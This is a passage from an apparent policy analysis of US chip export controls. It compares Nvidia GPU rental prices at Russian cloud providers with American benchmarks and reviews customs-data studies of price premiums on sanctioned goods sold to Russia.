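It is less clear how much of the shortage US export controls caused, because the Chinese government was also holding back roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025.

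People also disagree about whether offshore rental counts as a failure of the controls. Patel and colleagues argue that it benefited the United States because American companies earned the profits and the government could monitor Chinese laboratories' work and cut off their access almost instantly. The US government cannot monitor or cut off access to a server smuggled into Shenzhen.

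## Evidence from Russia, Iran and other sanctioned goods

Russia is a test of whether GPU prices can measure how well export controls work outside China. The US government bans most chip sales to Russia or requires a license that it often denies, according to a lawyer whom Gerut quotes. Russian cloud companies advertise restricted Nvidia chips anyway, and a few publish full price lists. Economists have also used customs records to estimate what Russia pays for many other controlled goods, with far more data than anyone has on GPUs.

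### GPU rents at Russian clouds

The clearest prices come from immers.cloud, a company with a data center in Moscow. In March 2026, its *GPU cloud servers* listed the A100 from $2.37 an hour, the H100 from $3.83 and the H200 from $4.74. Its *Cloud servers with NVIDIA H200* listed the same H200 price in August, and its *Cloud servers with NVIDIA H100* still listed the H100 at $3.83 in late November.

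Prices elsewhere in Russia seem to be higher. Cloud4Y's *Cloud GPU for Business in 2026*, an article by a competing provider, put the usual July price of an H100 at 350 to 500 rubles ($4.55 to $6.50) an hour. It adds that new H100s and H200s take weeks to arrive and cost more than on the world market.

The March benchmark is the H100 price at three American clouds, which Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* (2026) lists as $2.99 at Lambda, $3.67 at Google and $3.93 at AWS. The other benchmarks are on-demand prices at Nebius, which grew out of the Russian company Yandex. Nebius charged $3.50 for an H200 from October 2025. By June 2026 it charged $4.50 for the H200 and $3.85 for the H100, according to *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026). Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* now lists $5.40 for the H200 and $4.50 for the H100.

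| 2026 | Chip | Russian price per GPU-hour | Benchmark | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | H100, immers.cloud | $3.83 | $2.99–3.93, American clouds | −3% to +28% |
| March | H200, immers.cloud | $4.74 | $3.50, Nebius | +35% |
| July | H100, usual Russian range | $4.55–6.50 | $3.85, Nebius | +18% to +69% |
| August | H200, immers.cloud | $4.74 | $4.50, Nebius | +5% |
| Late November | H100, immers.cloud | $3.83 | $4.50, Nebius | −15% |

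The premium at immers.cloud shrank because Nebius raised its prices and immers.cloud did not. Yandex Cloud, which is much larger, raised most of its prices by only 5 to 8 percent in May, although it said its hardware costs had risen far more. Russian owners may have bought their chips earlier and more cheaply. The chips may also be sold out at the listed price. Cloud4Y advises customers to confirm that a card is in stock before relying on a price list.

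The November discount also partly reflects lower quality. The H100 at immers.cloud reads its memory at 2 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard version, so it is worse for inference.

Payment terms can change the result too. immers.cloud offers up to 50 percent off to customers who pay six months in advance. At the full discount, an H100 cost $1.92 in March, 18 percent less than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis gives for a one-year contract that month.

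### An exchange rate of 100 rubles

The dollar prices on Russian websites may not be what Russian customers pay. Yandex Cloud's *Compute Cloud pricing policy* lists a GPU on its newest platform, "V4", at $8.34 an hour without VAT for customers who sign with its companies in Serbia or Dubai. According to Cloud4Y, customers in Russia pay 1,016.90 rubles an hour, or 833.5 rubles without Russia's 22 percent VAT. Yandex is therefore converting at 100 rubles to the dollar, while Cloud4Y used a rate of about 77 in July. At Cloud4Y's rate, a Russian customer pays $10.82 before tax, 30 percent more than the dollar price.

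If immers.cloud also converts at 100 rubles to the dollar, its H100 costs 383 rubles, which is within Cloud4Y's range. At 77 rubles to the dollar, that is $4.97, and the July premium over Nebius would be 29 percent instead of zero. Cloud4Y doesn't say whether its prices include VAT. If they do, its July premium falls to between −3 and +38 percent.

Yandex's price can't settle the matter because the company doesn't name the chip. Compared with Nebius's June prices, $8.34 would be a premium of 117 percent for an H100, 85 percent for an H200 and 17 percent for a B200. Half of the ten Russian providers in Cloud4Y's comparison are listed as giving prices only on request. (One of them is immers.cloud, which publishes its prices.)

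A premium of 0 to 40 percent on the H100 in mid-2026 is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one company's price list and a competitor's summary of the market.

### Old chips and late arrivals

Old chips seem to be much more expensive to rent in Russia than in China. immers.cloud's *Dedicated servers with GPU* lists a server with two A100s at $3,172, apparently for 30 days, which works out to $2.20 per GPU-hour. The Shenzhen research institute that rented a similar A800 server in autumn 2025 paid $0.60 per GPU-hour. Even if Chinese rents for these chips had since tripled, as the highest sale prices did, they would be only $1.80.

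The relative prices also differ. An A100 costs half as much as an H200 at immers.cloud, while the institute paid about a third as much for an A800 as for an H200. One plausible reason is that China imported large numbers of A100s and A800s legally, while Russia probably had a much smaller stock when its supply was cut off.

Russian customers also wait longer for new chips. immers.cloud's *Pre-order GPU Servers* lists September 30, 2026 as the date its B300s became available, five months after Reuters reported B300 rents in China. The company first offered H100s in January 2024 but had none with NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between chips, until July 2025. For those 18 months, its H100 rent was therefore the price of a chip poorly suited to large training runs.

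Russian companies can't always rent GPUs from foreign clouds instead. Russian law requires companies to keep citizens' personal data on servers in Russia, as Cloud4Y points out, so a bank or hospital may have to pay the local price even when a GPU abroad is cheaper.

### Would Russian and Iranian buyers pay two premiums?

A Shenzhen vendor told the Washington Post in November 2026 that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him, Stan reports. He gave no prices, and vendors in that market are not very reliable sources. There are no Iranian rental prices to compare with the Russian ones, so an Iranian premium can't be estimated.

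In principle, a Russian who buys a server in Shenzhen should pay China's premium plus the cost of getting it to Russia. That cost is high because each server lost on the way has to be replaced at the Chinese price. If a B300 server costs $3.2 million in Shenzhen and one in ten is lost on the way to Moscow, the break-even price is $3.56 million, or $360,000 more. The same rate of loss adds only $67,000 to the price of a server bought for $600,000.

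But Russian buyers have other suppliers. A lawyer told Gerut that controlled goods typically reach Russia or China through a third country such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. Suppose a B300 server sells for $600,000 in one of these countries and half of all shipments are lost. The break-even price per delivered server is $1.2 million, still far below the Shenzhen price. A Russian buyer would pay both premiums only if the direct routes were almost closed or the buyer needed one machine urgently.

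Rents at immers.cloud are consistent with servers costing less in Russia than in China. The company charged $37.34 an hour for an eight-GPU H200 server in August. Under the assumptions used earlier for B300 owners, and if every hour were rented at full price, that rent would recover a purchase price of about $790,000. Sellers in China wanted $896,000 for such a server by the end of October. However, immers.cloud has offered H200s since September 2025 and may have bought its machines before prices rose, so its rents are weak evidence of what a Russian buyer would pay now.

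### What customs records show about Russia's other imports

Customs records give the value and quantity of each type of good that crosses a border. Dividing the value by the quantity gives an average price, which researchers can compare across countries and over time.

Three studies have examined the prices of Russia's imports since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), written for the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT), examines whether countries that had not joined the sanctions raised their prices. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a policy brief from the French research institute CEPII, tests several explanations for higher prices, including trade rerouted through third countries. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), written for the Kyiv School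 of Economics, covers 50 types of war-critical goods.

| Study | Data | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Exports to Russia from 14 countries, 2021–2024 | Goods not under export controls | +75%; no change for other goods |
| Korhonen and Simola, China only | Chinese exports, 2021–2024 | Similar goods sold to other countries | +87%; +9% elsewhere |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | 11.3 million observations, 2020 to June 2024 | Same product and origin, other destinations | +13% overall; +122% for strategic goods from countries without sanctions |
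| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Trading partners' monthly reports, to 2025 | China's other customers | About 300% in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Same | World market | Under 50% for most of the war |

The before-and-after formula applies directly to the Chinese figures in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Dividing 1.87 by 1.09 gives an excess increase of 72 percent. For Turkey, the researchers found that prices of sanctioned goods rose 25 to 55 percent compared with other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

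Dollar values alone can make shrinking trade look like growth. Between 2021 and 2024, the dollar value of Russia's ball bearing imports from China rose 76 percent, but the volume fell 13 percent, so the average price doubled. Part of the $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 may likewise reflect higher prices rather than more servers.

The two results from Risinger and Hilgenstock don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the average price worldwide, including better European parts, is $3. Russia pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price. The 300 percent figure may also partly reflect Russians buying better versions of the same product, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. A 300 percent premium is therefore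 compatible with a much smaller increase since the war began.

### Freight, middlemen or profit?

Emlinger and Lefebvre come closest to splitting a premium into its parts. They compared prices when goods left the exporting country with prices on arrival in Russia, which include freight and insurance. For strategic goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, their estimates imply that the departure price rose 45 percent and the ratio of arrival price to departure price rose 53 percent. These increases compound to the total of 122 percent.

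Emlinger and Lefebvre then tested whether rerouting explained the higher departure prices, using goods that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Serbia, Turkey and Uzbekistan bought from sanctioning countries and sold on to Russia. They found that it did not, since departure prices rose only about 5 percent for re-exported products, compared with 27 percent for others. They conclude that most of the overall increase was extra profit for exporters who no longer had to compete with Western companies.

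This resembles the finding that scarcity explains more of the B300 premium than the risk of seizure does. But for strategic goods alone, the estimates for re-exports are too imprecise to show a difference, and the test leaves out Hong Kong. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Hong Kong took over much of the sanctioning countries' trade with Russia in processors and other integrated circuits, possibly by re-exporting their products. Nobody has separated the costs of this trade in the same way, though it is the part of Russia's trade most like GPU smuggling.

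Chinese factories can legally sell Russia their own substitutes for most other sanctioned goods. Only Nvidia makes the B300, so a buyer in Shenzhen has to get a diverted one or accept a different chip.

### What a comparable GPU study would need

The customs studies have two big advantages over GPU price reporting. They cover large numbers of completed transactions, while the B300 data consist of a handful of prices, mostly asking prices. They can also compare controlled goods with uncontrolled ones, which helps remove the effects of freight costs, exchange rates and general demand.

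Customs data have serious weaknesses too. The code for processors and controllers covers everything from cheap microcontrollers to expensive chips, so a change in the mix can look like a change in price. A quote for an eight-GPU B300 server is much more specific. Russian records are also incomplete. KSE Institute (2026) had no comprehensive Russian data after 2023, so it relied on other countries' reports. The Insider found that Russian customs probably no longer keeps central records for some types of goods. Smugglers who declare a GPU server as something else would distort the figures for both products.

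A GPU study of similar quality would need:

- Signed contracts or invoices, with the chip, quantity, delivery date, tax and length of lease.
- Prices from the same sellers every week or month, starting before a new rule takes effect.
- Matching American prices, collected with a published method such as the one SemiAnalysis uses for its rental indexes.
- Prices in both countries for a similar product that the controls don't cover.

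The last item would add the most, and Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which Chinese companies can buy legally, is one candidate. Suppose the ratio of Chinese to American prices rises to 5 times its earlier level for the B300 and to 1.5 times for the legal card. Dividing 5 by 1.5 suggests that the restriction raised the relative price by a factor of 3.3, with the rest due to stronger Chinese demand. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because companies that can't get a B300 buy the legal card instead and push its price up. Korhonen and Simola found something similar in Russia, where some countries also raised their prices for goods outside the sanctions.

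Even 50 matched contracts a quarter would be a large improvement. Banks and leasing companies in China already hold such documents, but they have little reason to publish them.

### Whether the markups faded

The initial shock to Russian prices partly faded. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculated what Russia would have paid if it had kept buying the same products from the same countries as before the invasion. That cost jumped by more than 50 percent during 2022, then settled about 20 percent above its level at the end of 2021. Russia's actual import prices rose less because it switched to cheaper suppliers, whose goods were probably of lower quality.

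Markups on the most sensitive goods lasted much longer. Korhonen and Simola found that the effect of sanctions on prices seemed to be intensifying by 2024. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia paid China for these goods doubled in 2023, when the value of China's exports of them to Russia rose sharply. They also found that the premium kept rising as Russia came to depend more on China. For computer-controlled machine tools, it rose from a modest level before the war to nearly 300 percent in 2025. New routes restored some of the supply but left Russia with few alternatives to China.

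The premium over the world market has recently fallen, though Risinger and Hilgenstock say this needs further investigation. They also found no immediate rise in the premium after December 2023, when the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. This prominent enforcement measure, like the Supermicro prosecution, had no obvious effect on prices.

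GPU premiums in China have followed both patterns. The markup on an A100 had almost disappeared by September 2024, but the premium on a B300 server rose sharply in 2026, after smugglers had established their routes. If Russia is a guide, the B300 premium is more likely to fall because buyers gain another source of comparable chips, such as Huawei or licensed imports, than because time passes.
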